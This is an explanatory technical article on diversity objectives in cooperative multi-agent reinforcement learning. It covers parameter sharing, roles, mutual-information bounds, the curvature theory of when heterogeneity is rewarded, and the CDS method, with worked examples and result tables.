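# Diversity objectives in cooperative multi-agent learning: role information and maximum entropy

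## Shared policies, roles and the information they carry

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents can learn, by trial and error, to earn a shared reward. The agents might be robots in a warehouse, units in a strategy game or players in a football simulator. In many current systems, all the agents run copies of a single neural network. This speeds up learning but tends to make the agents behave alike, which is a problem whenever the task needs a division of labour. Some methods address this by adding a term to the training objective that encourages differences between agents. The term usually comes from information theory and often involves a role, which is a variable fed into an agent's policy. Agents with similar role values behave similarly.

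Suppose two identical drones hover side by side, equally far from two fires, A and B, each in a different building. Each drone must pick a fire without hearing from the other. The team earns 1 if the drones go to different fires and 0 if they go to the same one. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scene to motivate its method. Because both drones start with similar observations, they are likely to take up the same role early on and fly to the same fire.

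### The decision problem and how agents train for it

Researchers usually model such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in a state s, which the agents may not fully observe. Agent i receives its own observation and chooses an action based on its trajectory τᵢ, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. The agents' joint action moves the world to a new state with some probability and gives the team a single reward. A solution is a set of policies πᵢ(aᵢ|τᵢ), one per agent, that together maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny cases. Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case complexity is essentially doubly exponential, because each agent needs an action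 for every history it might experience and every agent's choices affect every other's.

The most common way to train agents for a Dec-POMDP is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and all the agents' observations. During execution, each agent chooses its actions using only its own trajectory.

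Parameter sharing, or training one network that all agents use, fits easily into this scheme. Each agent's experience then improves every other agent's policy, and the number of parameters hardly grows with team size. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes parameter sharing as the standard way to scale and notes that people often treat it as a harmless engineering choice.

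### What sharing does to the two drones

Let α be the probability that the shared policy picks fire A. Both drones have the same input, so α is the same for both, and they go to different fires with probability

α(1−α) + (1−α)α = 2α(1−α).

This is largest at α = ½, where it equals 0.5, while the optimum is 1. The best a shared policy can do is therefore to toss a coin for each drone. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved this result in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for what they call the XOR game, which has the same payoffs. A shared policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value does worse, because both drones compute the same values, pick the same fire and earn nothing.

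Suppose the drones have separate policies, with probabilities α₁ and α₂ of picking A. The expected reward is α₁(1−α₂) + α₂(1−α₁), and its slope in α₁ is 1−2α₂. If drone 2 leans towards A, this slope is negative, so learning moves drone 1 towards B, which in turn moves drone 2 further towards A. A chance difference between the drones therefore grows until each picks a different fire. Fu and colleagues proved that gradient learning with separate policies can reach an optimum this way. Under a shared policy, both drones always have the same probability of picking A, so no such difference can arise. If they lean towards A, both slopes are negative and learning moves the probability back towards ½, where it settles on the coin toss.

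The same tendency appears less starkly in richer tasks. In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute it to agents taking similar actions under similar observations. Their example is a simulated football team with shared parameters, whose players all compete for the ball.

The argument depends on the drones having identical inputs. Amato points out that agents sharing a network can still act differently because their histories differ, and that designers can add an agent's index to its input to increase specialisation. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, appends a one-hot identifier, a vector with a single 1 in the agent's own position, so that agents can take on different roles despite sharing a network. In principle, this solves the drone problem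 completely, because one network can represent the policy "drone 1 to A, drone 2 to B".

Whether the network learns it is another matter. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tested this on a pair of games with n agents and n actions. In the Specialisation Game an agent earns 1 for an action nobody else chose and 1/k for an action that k agents chose. With two agents this is the drone problem with a consolation prize of 0.5 for going to the same fire, which lifts the ceiling for a shared policy without indices from 0.5 to 0.75. The Synchronisation Game pays for choosing the same action instead. Episodes lasted ten steps, and agents observed everyone's previous action. The mean rewards over ten runs were:

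| Agents | Specialisation: separate networks | Specialisation: shared | Specialisation: shared, with index | Synchronisation: separate networks | Synchronisation: shared | Synchronisation: shared, with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

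In the Specialisation Game, the plain shared network scores 1/n at every n, which is what the agents earn when they all choose the same action. Giving the network each agent's index recovers only part of the loss. The ranking reverses in the Synchronisation Game, where sixteen separate networks almost never choose the same action, so abandoning sharing does not work in every game.

Tessera and colleagues trace the index's weakness to conflicting gradients. An update that teaches drone 1 to go to A under a given observation also changes the weights that drone 2 uses under that observation. When they removed everything but the index from the input, the score rose at every team size they tested, and the agents' gradients went from opposing each other to being nearly orthogonal. In a one-shot version of the game, with no previous actions to observe, the index alone was enough for near-optimal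 play.

These were single-layer networks trained for 10,000 steps, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the same ordering held in Dispersion, a two-dimensional task where four agents must collect different pieces of food. After 20 million steps with standard algorithms, separate networks had found the optimal policy and shared ones had not. In Navigation, where agents receive a steady reward for approaching their goals, shared networks did about as well as separate ones in teams of two and four, even when each agent had its own goal. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tasks. Sharing helped in a traffic task with interchangeable agents and helped less where agents had specialised jobs, as in controlling a robotic hand or the voltage of a power grid.

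The HyperMARL remedy changes the architecture but not the training objective. A second network generates each agent's weights from that agent's index, which keeps the index separate from the observations. On Dispersion, this matched using a separate network for each agent in both reward and diversity. Changing only the architecture is therefore an alternative to adding an information term to the objective.

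### Value factorisation

Many role methods learn values and derive the policy from them. The value of an action, written Q, is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it. A team's joint value, Q_tot, depends on the actions of all its agents. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a joint value offers no obvious way for one agent to choose its action alone. Value factorisation therefore builds Q_tot from individual values Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ). *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) computes Q_tot as their sum.

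QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in its fullest form, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

A mixing network combines the agents' individual values Qᵢ into Q_tot. Its weights, which further networks generate from the true state, are never negative, so Q_tot never decreases when a Qᵢ increases. As a result, if each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ, the joint action also has the highest Q_tot. This property is called Individual-Global-Max. After training, the designer discards the mixing network and each agent keeps its own Qᵢ.

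No QMIX network can represent the payoffs in the two-drone problem, with or without shared parameters. If drone 1 values A at least as highly as B, monotonicity requires Q_tot(A,A) ≥ Q_tot(B,A), but Q_tot(A,A) should be 0 and Q_tot(B,A) should be 1. If drone 1 values B at least as highly as A, the same contradiction arises between (B,B) and (A,B). Rashid and colleagues state more generally that the factorisation fails whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Fu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for every method that satisfies Individual-Global-Max.

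The result concerns values, and a network with wrong values can still choose good actions. If drone 1 ranks fire A first and drone 2 ranks fire B first, greedy choice sends one drone to each fire, which is optimal. The drones lack a basis for choosing between the two optimal arrangements, and a role can supply it.

### The test environments

Most experiments on roles use a handful of simulated games, which differ in how closely they resemble the drone problem.

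*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, with a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6, and the game's scripted AI commands the opposing army. By default the team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, and success is usually measured by the share of battles won. In the "corridor" scenario, six melee units face twenty-four smaller enemies. Some teams mix unit types, such as a healer with two kinds of infantry. Each agent observes the types of the units in its sight range, so a shared network already has some information for telling the agents apart.

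Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) revised the benchmark in *SMACv2* after finding that agents could win many of the original battles without observing the battlefield. SMACv2 draws unit types and starting positions at random for each episode and uses the game's true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range for melee units. An agent's index therefore carries no information about which type of unit it will control. A division of labour that assigns jobs by index will not transfer from one episode to the next, so roles have to depend on the situation.

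*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) is a three-dimensional simulator with realistic physics. It offers full matches at three levels of difficulty and a set of shorter drills, the Football Academy. Agents choose among 19 actions, such as moving, passing and shooting, and the reward often depends only on goals scored or conceded. In *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every player receives the same 115 numbers describing the whole pitch, and only the agent's index differs. This is close to the situation of the two drones, and it makes football a harder test of a shared policy than a battle in which each unit has its own local view.

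The Multi-Particle Environments, which Lowe and colleagues released in 2017, are much simpler. Point-like agents move and interact on a plane in cooperative and competitive tasks that centre on communication and low-level continuous control. The environments take little compute to run and are easy to inspect.

### Where the idea of a role came from

The idea of dividing work into roles is far older than its use in machine learning. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), an early method for learning roles, starts from Adam Smith's pin factory, where making a single pin takes up to eighteen distinct tasks, and also cites the division of labour among bees and ants. Designers of multi-agent systems used roles well before deep learning. They split a task into sub-tasks, gave each role its responsibilities and assigned agents to the roles, which greatly reduced the number of policies to consider.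 This worked for problems with a clear structure, such as software engineering, but someone had to know that structure in advance, and the roles could not change when circumstances did.

Early deep-learning methods still used hand-supplied roles. Sunehag and colleagues got their best results from value decomposition when they combined it with weight sharing and gave the agents role information. Later methods still share weights but learn the roles. Goel and colleagues treat an agent's role as a hidden variable that can change over time and depends on the agent's own history. The shared policy takes a learned representation of the role as an extra input.

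A network in that arrangement can still learn to ignore the extra input, and then the drones have role labels but all fly to the same fire. To reward roles that affect behaviour, a designer needs a measure of how strongly role and behaviour are related.

### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose one drone has a role R, which is "A" or "B" with probability ½ each. A camera on the ground observes O, the half of the site the drone is flying in.

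The entropy of a random variable is its average uncertainty:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log p(r).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, where one bit is 0.693 nats. Two equally likely roles have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observation is known:

H(R|O) = −Σ p(r,o) log p(r|o).

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

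I(R;O) = H(R) − H(R|O).

It is symmetric, so the role tells as much about the observation as the observation does about the role.

If the drone turns up on its role's side of the site 90% of the time, whichever role it has, then H(R|O) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the policy ignores the role, so that the drone is on its role's side only 50% of the time, the mutual information is 0, even though the entropy of the role is still 1 bit.

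Spreading roles out and making them informative are therefore separate aims. Maximising only the entropy of the role distribution can produce evenly spread labels that have no effect on behaviour. Entropy still limits how informative roles can be, because mutual information cannot exceed H(R). If nine drones in ten have role A and the rest have role B, the role has 0.469 bits of entropy, so behaviour can carry at most 0.469 bits of information about the role, even if the policy always follows it.

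Achieving both aims is still not enough. If each drone picks its role by flipping its own fair coin and always flies to the matching fire, each role has 1 bit of entropy and carries 1 bit of information about behaviour. But half the time both drones pick the same role, so the expected reward is 0.5, the same as under a shared policy with no roles. This happens because both quantities are measured for each drone separately, while the reward depends on how the two drones' roles relate to each other.

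Conditional mutual information asks what one variable adds when a third is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

If drones start in different places and each is given the role of the fire it can see, role and action match perfectly. Their mutual information is 1 bit if both fires are equally common. But the drone's view already determines both its role and its action, so the mutual information conditional on that view is 0. A designer who wants roles to contribute something beyond the current observation has to condition on that observation, as ROMA does.

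The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The divergence is asymmetric. It is 0.531 bits from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) and 0.737 bits in the other direction. The first figure equals the mutual information above because I(R;O) is the average divergence from the distribution of roles after the observation to the distribution before it. The divergence is never negative. It equals −Σ p ln(q/p), and since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most 0.

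### A lower bound that a network can compute

For real agents the quantity of interest is usually I(R;τ), the information between a role and a whole trajectory. It is easy to write down:

I(R;τ) = H(R) + E[log p(r|τ)],

where the average E runs over the roles and trajectories that the current policy produces. The trouble is p(r|τ), the true probability of each role given what the agent did. Computing it would mean summing over every way the policy and the world could have produced that trajectory.

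The way round this is to train a second network, q(r|τ), to guess the role from the trajectory. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the awkward term in two:

E[log p(r|τ)] = E[log q(r|τ)] + E[log (p(r|τ)/q(r|τ))].

For any fixed trajectory, averaging the last term over roles gives D(p(·|τ)‖q(·|τ)), which is never negative. Dropping it can only lower the total, so

I(R;τ) ≥ H(R) + E[log q(r|τ)].

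This is the variational lower bound. A designer who knows the role distribution can estimate the right side from samples. The gap between the two sides equals the average divergence between the true probabilities and the guesses.

In the camera example, the correct guesser assigns 90% to the role matching the drone's position, and its bound equals the true information, 0.531 bits. An overconfident guesser that assigns 99% gets a bound of 0.323 bits, and one that always answers 50–50 gets 0. A designer therefore cannot tell from a low bound alone whether the roles carry little information or the guesser is bad.

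Training updates q and the agents' policies separately. Improving q tightens the bound without changing any agent's behaviour. Rewarding the agents with log q(r|τ) changes their behaviour, because they earn more reward when their actions reveal their role. H(R) is constant and can be ignored if the role distribution is fixed, but it becomes a third quantity to optimise if the distribution is learned. The role labels can then spread out without meaning anything, as already described.

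The same step works with a network that predicts behaviour from the role. Since I(R;τ) also equals E[log p(τ|r) − log p(τ)], replacing p(τ|r) with a learned q(τ|r) again gives a lower bound. Li and colleagues use this form for an agent's next observation, with the agent's identity in place of a role. However, p(τ), the probability of the behaviour across all roles, usually needs estimating too, and an error in that estimate pushes the result upwards. The result may then exceed the true mutual information, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The first form avoids this problem when the role distribution is known.

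## Deciding whether the task rewards different behaviour

A diversity term rewards differences between agents whether or not the task does. In the Synchronisation Game, where agents earn reward by choosing the same action, such a term would push the team away from its best behaviour. A designer therefore first needs to know whether agents that behave differently can earn more than agents that behave alike. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, show that for many tasks the designer can tell this from the shape of the reward function.

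### Efforts, scores and the heterogeneity gain

In their model, N agents divide effort among M tasks. Agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j. Efforts are never negative, and each agent's efforts add up to at most 1. Effort can stand for anything an agent contributes, such as troops sent to a battlefield or closeness to a goal. An inner operator T turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer operator U combines the scores into the team's reward:

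R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M)).

Reordering the inputs to either operator doesn't change its output, so agents are interchangeable and so are tasks. Increasing an input never lowers the output.

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when all must divide it identically:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom.

It cannot be negative, because a team that is free to differ can also choose to act alike.

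Suppose the two drones each divide one load of water between fires A and B. A fire's score is the larger of the two shares it receives (inner max), and the team's reward is the lower of the two fires' scores (outer min). If both drones give a share c to A and 1−c to B, the reward is the smaller of c and 1−c, which is at most ½. If each drone gives its whole load to a different fire, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1, so the gain from behaving differently is ½.

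If a fire's score is instead the average share it receives (inner mean), the two scores always add up to 1, so the lower one cannot exceed ½. Two drones that both split their water evenly already reach ½, so the gain from behaving differently is 0.

The results change if a drone must drop its whole load on one fire. Identical drones then leave the other fire with nothing and earn 0 under either rule. Specialists earn 1 with inner max and ½ with inner mean, so those are also the gains. The inner-max case is the original two-drone problem, except that identical drones can't toss coins, because in the theory they must make the same allocation every time.

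### The curvature theorems

The general results depend on how a score responds to inequality among its inputs. One list of numbers majorizes another if the two have the same total and, for every k, the k largest numbers in the first add up to at least as much as the k largest in the second. The first list is then at least as unequal as the second. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (½, ½). A symmetric function is Schur-convex if its value never falls when its inputs become more unequal in this sense, and Schur-concave if its value never rises. It is strictly Schur-convex if its value always rises unless the two lists are reorderings of each other. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both because it depends only on the total.

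All three theorems assume at least two agents, at least two tasks and effort that agents can divide freely.

Theorem 3.1 applies when every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer operator strictly increases with each score. Under these conditions, either the gain is positive or every optimal identical allocation is trivial, meaning that all agents put all their effort into the same task. The proof takes a non-trivial identical allocation and concentrates each task's effort in fewer agents without changing the task's total effort. This makes the efforts on a task more unequal, which raises its score and therefore the team's reward.

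The exception for trivial allocations matters. Suppose a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts and the reward is the sum of the scores. Two specialists earn 1 + 1 = 2, but two agents that both work only on one task also earn 2, so behaving differently brings no gain. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, specialists still earn 2, while agents that divide their effort identically always earn √2, about 1.41, because the square root lowers the reward for neglecting a task. Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is positive when a task's score is a sum of strictly convex functions of effort, the reward is a sum of strictly concave, increasing functions of the scores, and every function equals 0 at 0.

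Theorem 3.2 shows that the gain is 0 whenever every inner operator is Schur-concave. If every agent switches from any given allocation to the team's average allocation, the total effort on each task stays the same but is spread evenly across agents, so neither the task scores nor the reward can fall.

By **Theorem 3.3**, the gain is 0 if the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex and three conditions hold: scores are never negative, a task with no effort scores 0, and the scores add up to the same constant under every allocation that uses all the effort. The best outcome then puts the whole constant on one task, which identical agents can achieve by all working on it. The constant-sum condition is demanding and fails even with inner max, where the drones' scores add up to 1 when both split their water evenly and to 2 when they specialise.

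Min and max do not in general meet the strictness conditions of Theorem 3.1. An outer min, for example, does not move when only the higher of two scores rises. Amir and colleagues therefore worked out the nine combinations of min, mean and max case by case:

| Outer operator | Effort | Inner min | Inner mean | Inner max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min | divisible | 0 | 0 | (M−1)/M |
| min | all-or-nothing | 0 | ⌊N/M⌋/N | 1 if N ≥ M, otherwise 0 |
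| mean | divisible | 0 | 0 | (M−1)/M |
| mean | all-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | (min(M,N)−1)/M |
| max | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

⌊N/M⌋ is N/M rounded down. The entries for divisible effort hold when there are at least as many agents as tasks. With two agents and three tasks, one agent has to cover two tasks. Under outer min and inner max, the team therefore earns at most ½, compared with ⅓ for identical agents, so the gain is only ⅙.

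Two standard games show why the type of effort matters. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels spread their troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent. Each battlefield's outcome depends only on the total number of troops sent there, not on which colonel sent them, so the gain is 0. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect a food item when enough of them stand on its cell. Again only the total counts, but an agent cannot stand on two cells at once. If one agent is enough for each item, identical agents collect one item per step, while agents that spread out collect as many as there are agents or items, whichever is fewer.

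### Gains that agents learn in practice

The theory describes the best possible allocations in a single decision. To see whether learning agents follow it, Amir and colleagues trained teams whose agents had separate networks and teams whose agents shared one, then subtracted the shared-network team's reward from the separate-network team's. In the simplest test, the teams trained for 12 million frames on a one-step matrix game with four agents, four tasks and no observations.

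In Multi-goal-capture, agents move on a plane towards goals, and an agent's effort on a goal increases with its relative closeness to that goal. In 2v2 Tag, two learning chasers pursue two scripted escapees among obstacles, and a chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee and 0 otherwise. The experiments in both environments ran for 30 million frames. The gains below are means over nine random seeds, and the last two columns use each environment's own reward scale.

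| Outer, inner | Matrix, divisible: predicted | Matrix, divisible: learned | Matrix, all-or-nothing: predicted and learned | Multi-goal-capture | 2v2 Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min, min | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| min, mean | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| min, max | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.21 | 3.47 |
| mean, min | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| mean, mean | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
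| mean, max | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| max, min | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| max, mean | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| max, max | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The row for outer min and inner mean is the most informative. The theory predicts no gain when effort is divisible and a positive gain when it is all-or-nothing, and the agents show almost no gain in Multi-goal-capture and a clear gain in Tag. The weakest support is the Tag result for outer mean and inner max, where the standard deviation across seeds was 1.44, four times the mean.

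Under outer min and inner max, agents that share a network in Multi-goal-capture head for the midpoint between the two goals, which is the (½, ½) allocation from the worked example. Agents with separate networks head for different goals.

The negative entries, which cannot be true heterogeneity gains, appear because separate networks need longer to learn to act alike. In an all-or-nothing matrix game with eight agents and eight tasks, where all eight agents had to pick the same task, separate networks were 0.75 behind on average after 12 million frames, although the predicted gain was 0.

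A measured gain can also be too large. In the two-agent all-or-nothing game with outer min and inner max, the measured gain was exactly 1, so the shared network must have scored 0, although choosing actions by coin toss would have earned 0.5.

Larger teams and messier rewards gave similar results. With eight chasers and three escapees, Amir and colleagues found a gain of 1.24 over eight seeds for outer min with inner max, and negative gains for all three control reward shapes. In a football drill, they added scores for attending to the ball and to an opponent on top of the usual reward for moving the ball towards the goal. After 120 million frames, the gain over six seeds was 1.76 for outer min with inner max and 1.18 for outer mean with inner max. It was close to 0 for the two controls, mean with mean and min with min. The curvature test worked here even though it covered only part of the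 reward, but this was a single drill.

### Searching for rewards that favour difference

Amir and colleagues also developed an algorithm that searches for rewards under which agents gain from behaving differently from one another. Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS) trains one team with separate networks and another with a shared network, side by side in an environment with adjustable parameters. It adjusts the parameters to increase the first team's return relative to the second's, using gradients passed back through the whole episode by a differentiable simulator. Minimising this difference instead finds rewards for which a shared policy is enough.

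They ran it on Multi-goal-capture with softmax operators. A softmax operator takes a weighted average of its inputs, with each input x weighted in proportion to exp(tx). It equals the mean at t = 0 and approaches the maximum as t grows and the minimum as t falls. For two agents and two tasks, an inner t of 2 and an outer t of 0 or below guarantee a gain of at least 0.38, and this bound approaches ½ as the inner t grows.

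HetGPS started with the mean for both operators. Over 90 million frames and 13 seeds, it moved the inner operator towards max and the outer one towards min, as the theory predicts. It did the same with power sums, which add up xᵗ. Three runs started from the opposite arrangement, with the inner t at −5 and the outer t at 5. After 100 million frames, the inner t averaged about 23 and the outer t about −17.

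These runs confirm the direction of the theory's prediction, but only in one environment and within two families of operators that contain the predicted answer. HetGPS also maximises the measured gain, so it can favour rewards that are merely hard for a shared network to learn.

### Different networks and different behaviour

The theorems compare identical and differing allocations and make no assumption about networks. Amir and colleagues call differences in what agents do behavioural heterogeneity, and differences in their parameters neural heterogeneity. To test whether richer observations could replace separate networks, they gave the shared-network agents in Multi-goal-capture a sensor for nearby teammates and raised its range from 0 to 0.35, using four seeds. The measured gain from separate networks shrank as the range grew, because the agents could see each other and choose different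 goals. The task still rewarded a division of labour, but the agents no longer needed separate networks to achieve it.

When agents share a network, different behaviour that depends on their observations can be fragile. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, placed two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass except at a recess. Separate networks learned to give way within about 20 training iterations. A shared network needed about 300, and learned to use the robots' positions and velocities to decide which one gives way. On real robots, whose velocity estimates are noisy, the shared policy kept switching which robot gave way and finished only 5 of 10 runs within a minute, while the separate policies did as well as in simulation. In another task, a large and a small robot had to use different gaps in a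 wall, but their observations did not reveal their sizes, and the shared network never got them through.

More recent work suggests that a larger shared network would not solve the problem. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied tasks with successive phases. A single policy did about as well as several when neighbouring phases required the same behaviour, but clearly worse when they required different behaviour, and adding parameters did not help. Tessera and colleagues attributed a similar weakness in multi-agent games to conflicting gradients. In the phase-structured tasks, conflicting gradients were not the main cause, and the evidence suggested that the difficulty came from learning many behaviours at once.

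Measuring how differently agents behave therefore requires comparing their actions, rather than relying on the gap between shared and separate networks. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) make this comparison in *System Neural Diversity*.

### What to ask of a reward function

A positive gain means the best differing policies earn more reward than the best identical ones, but it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the better policies. The theory covers only rewards that a designer can express through efforts, which may exclude tasks such as several robots handling one object.

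The curvature criterion also assumes that agents are interchangeable. When agents differ in what they can do, they often need to behave differently whatever the curvature. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five types of agent heterogeneity. Other methods can do better when the team is uniform. Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CORD*, found that their role method did best in 8 of 12 StarCraft generalisation tests, while a rival that they say works only in homogeneous settings did best in two.

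Finally, the environment's dynamics can require agents to behave differently even if the reward does not. In the corridor, one robot has to give way because there is no room for two. Amir and colleagues leave open how such dynamics interact with curvature.

With those limits in mind, a designer can ask the following before training anything:

1. Can an agent divide its effort, or must it commit to one task at a time? If it must commit, even a score that depends only on total effort can reward a division of labour.
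2. If the total effort on a task stays fixed, does the score rise when fewer agents supply it? If it never does and effort is divisible, identical agents can reach the best reward, and a diversity term cannot raise that maximum.
3. Can a high score on one task make up for neglecting another? The less it can, the more likely the team is to need specialists.
4. What do agents observe that could tell them apart, and how reliable is it during execution? A teammate sensor or an index may be enough without a diversity term.
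5. Does anything outside the reward, such as a narrow passage or a difference in equipment, force agents to act differently?

For a small team, the designer can also compute R_het and R_hom by trying the possible allocations. If the reward is too complicated for that, the designer can train shared and separate networks and compare them. Training has to run long enough for a fair comparison, because separate networks may learn slowly at first and still end up performing better.

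## Rewarding agents for being distinguishable from one another

A designer who expects a team to need specialists can base an information term on the index each agent already has. The term rewards the team when an observer could tell from an agent's behaviour which agent it was. In the drone problem, this avoids a weakness of picking roles by coin toss, which can give two drones the same role. Every drone has a different index, so if each drone's choice of fire fully reveals its index, the drones must be choosing different fires.

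### How much an index can reveal

The mutual information between an agent's trajectory and its index, I(τ;id) = H(id) − H(id|τ), cannot exceed H(id). Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, point out that every agent contributes the same number of trajectories to a training step. Each of the N indices therefore has probability 1/N, and

H(id) = −N × (1/N) log(1/N) = log N.

The limit is 0.693 nats for two drones and 1.386 nats for four agents. A team reaches it when no two agents ever produce the same trajectory, regardless of how the trajectories differ. If two drones both fly to fire A, but one always passes a chimney on the left and the other always passes it on the right, they reach the limit but earn no task reward.

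### From whole trajectories to a reward at each step

Li and colleagues maximise this quantity in their method, CDS. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the first observation, of each action given the history so far, and of each new observation given the history and the action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

I(τ;id) = E[ log p(o₀|id)/p(o₀) + Σₜ log p(aₜ|τₜ,id)/p(aₜ|τₜ) + Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁|τₜ,aₜ,id)/p(oₜ₊₁|τₜ,aₜ) ].

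The initial term depends only on where the environment places the agents, so CDS omits it. The action term measures how much the index helps predict an agent's next action when its history is known. The observation term does the same for its next observation.

CDS agents usually take their highest-valued action and occasionally a random one, so two agents with quite different values but the same highest-valued action would look identical. In the action term, CDS therefore replaces p(a|τ,id) with a Boltzmann softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β₁Q). The result is again a lower bound, though the final reward departs from it slightly by averaging over the softmax's actions instead of those the agent takes.

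The denominator p(a|τ) is the team's average policy for a given history. Strictly, each agent's weight in this average should be the probability that the history belongs to that agent. CDS instead gives every agent a weight of 1/N, which produced better and steadier results than learned weights did on one StarCraft map.

This shortcut changes the objective. In the exact sum, later actions add no information once the history has revealed the index, so a whole episode contributes at most log N. With equal weights, the action term can reach log N at every step, so agents earn the bonus for as long as they keep acting differently. Suppose the softmax gives one drone a 0.9 probability of heading for A and the other 0.1. The term is then 0.368 nats per step, and after two steps the total exceeds the exact sum's limit of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

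For the observation term, one network, q, predicts the next observation with the index as an input, and another, q₂, predicts it without the index. Li and colleagues also tried predicting the index from the next observation, an easier problem, but this performed noticeably worse. They suspect that training two separate predictors also encourages agents to seek unfamiliar observations, in which case some of the benefit comes from exploration rather than from making agents distinguishable.

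The complete intrinsic reward is an average over agents, which the whole team receives:

r_int = E_id[ β₂ D(softmax(β₁Q(·|τ,id)) ‖ p(·|τ)) + β₁ log q(o′|τ,a,id) − log q₂(o′|τ,a) ].

The team learns from the task reward plus β times r_int. The factor β₂ sets the weight of the action part, and β₁ changes what the observation part measures. With accurate predictors, that part equals

I(o′;id|τ,a) + (1−β₁) H(o′|τ,a,id),

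which is pure identity information only when β₁ is 1. None of the published settings uses 1. The value is 0.5 in football, which also rewards each agent for having unpredictable observations, and 2 on several StarCraft maps, which penalises unpredictability.

### Keeping most of the value function shared

A network that receives no index cannot give agents different policies, however large the reward for differing. CDS splits each agent's value into a shared part and an individual part:

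Qᵢ(a|τ) = Q_shared(a|τ) + Q_indᵢ(a|τ).

All agents share one output layer and the layers that encode the trajectory, and each agent also has its own output layer. An L1 penalty adds λ times the absolute size of the values from the agents' own layers to the training loss. This tends to push small values to zero, so an agent should depart from the shared values only where doing so earns enough reward. QPLEX, a mixing network that can represent any joint value that satisfies Individual-Global-Max, combines the agents' values.

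Li and colleagues examined this split in a grid game called Pac-Men. Four agents start in a central room, and each sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Four outer rooms hold three dots each, at the ends of paths 4, 8, 8 and 12 cells long. New dots appear only when every room is empty, so a team that neglects one room runs out of dots. The team earns a reward of 1 per dot and loses 0.1 on any step when no agent eats.

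The CDS agents spread out over the four rooms and learned the best strategy faster than two earlier diversity methods, EOI and MAVEN. Relative to the shared values, the individual values varied most between actions in the central room and along the paths, while the shared values dominated in the outer rooms. So the agents used their individual layers to choose different rooms and the shared layer to search for dots, which is the same task in every room.

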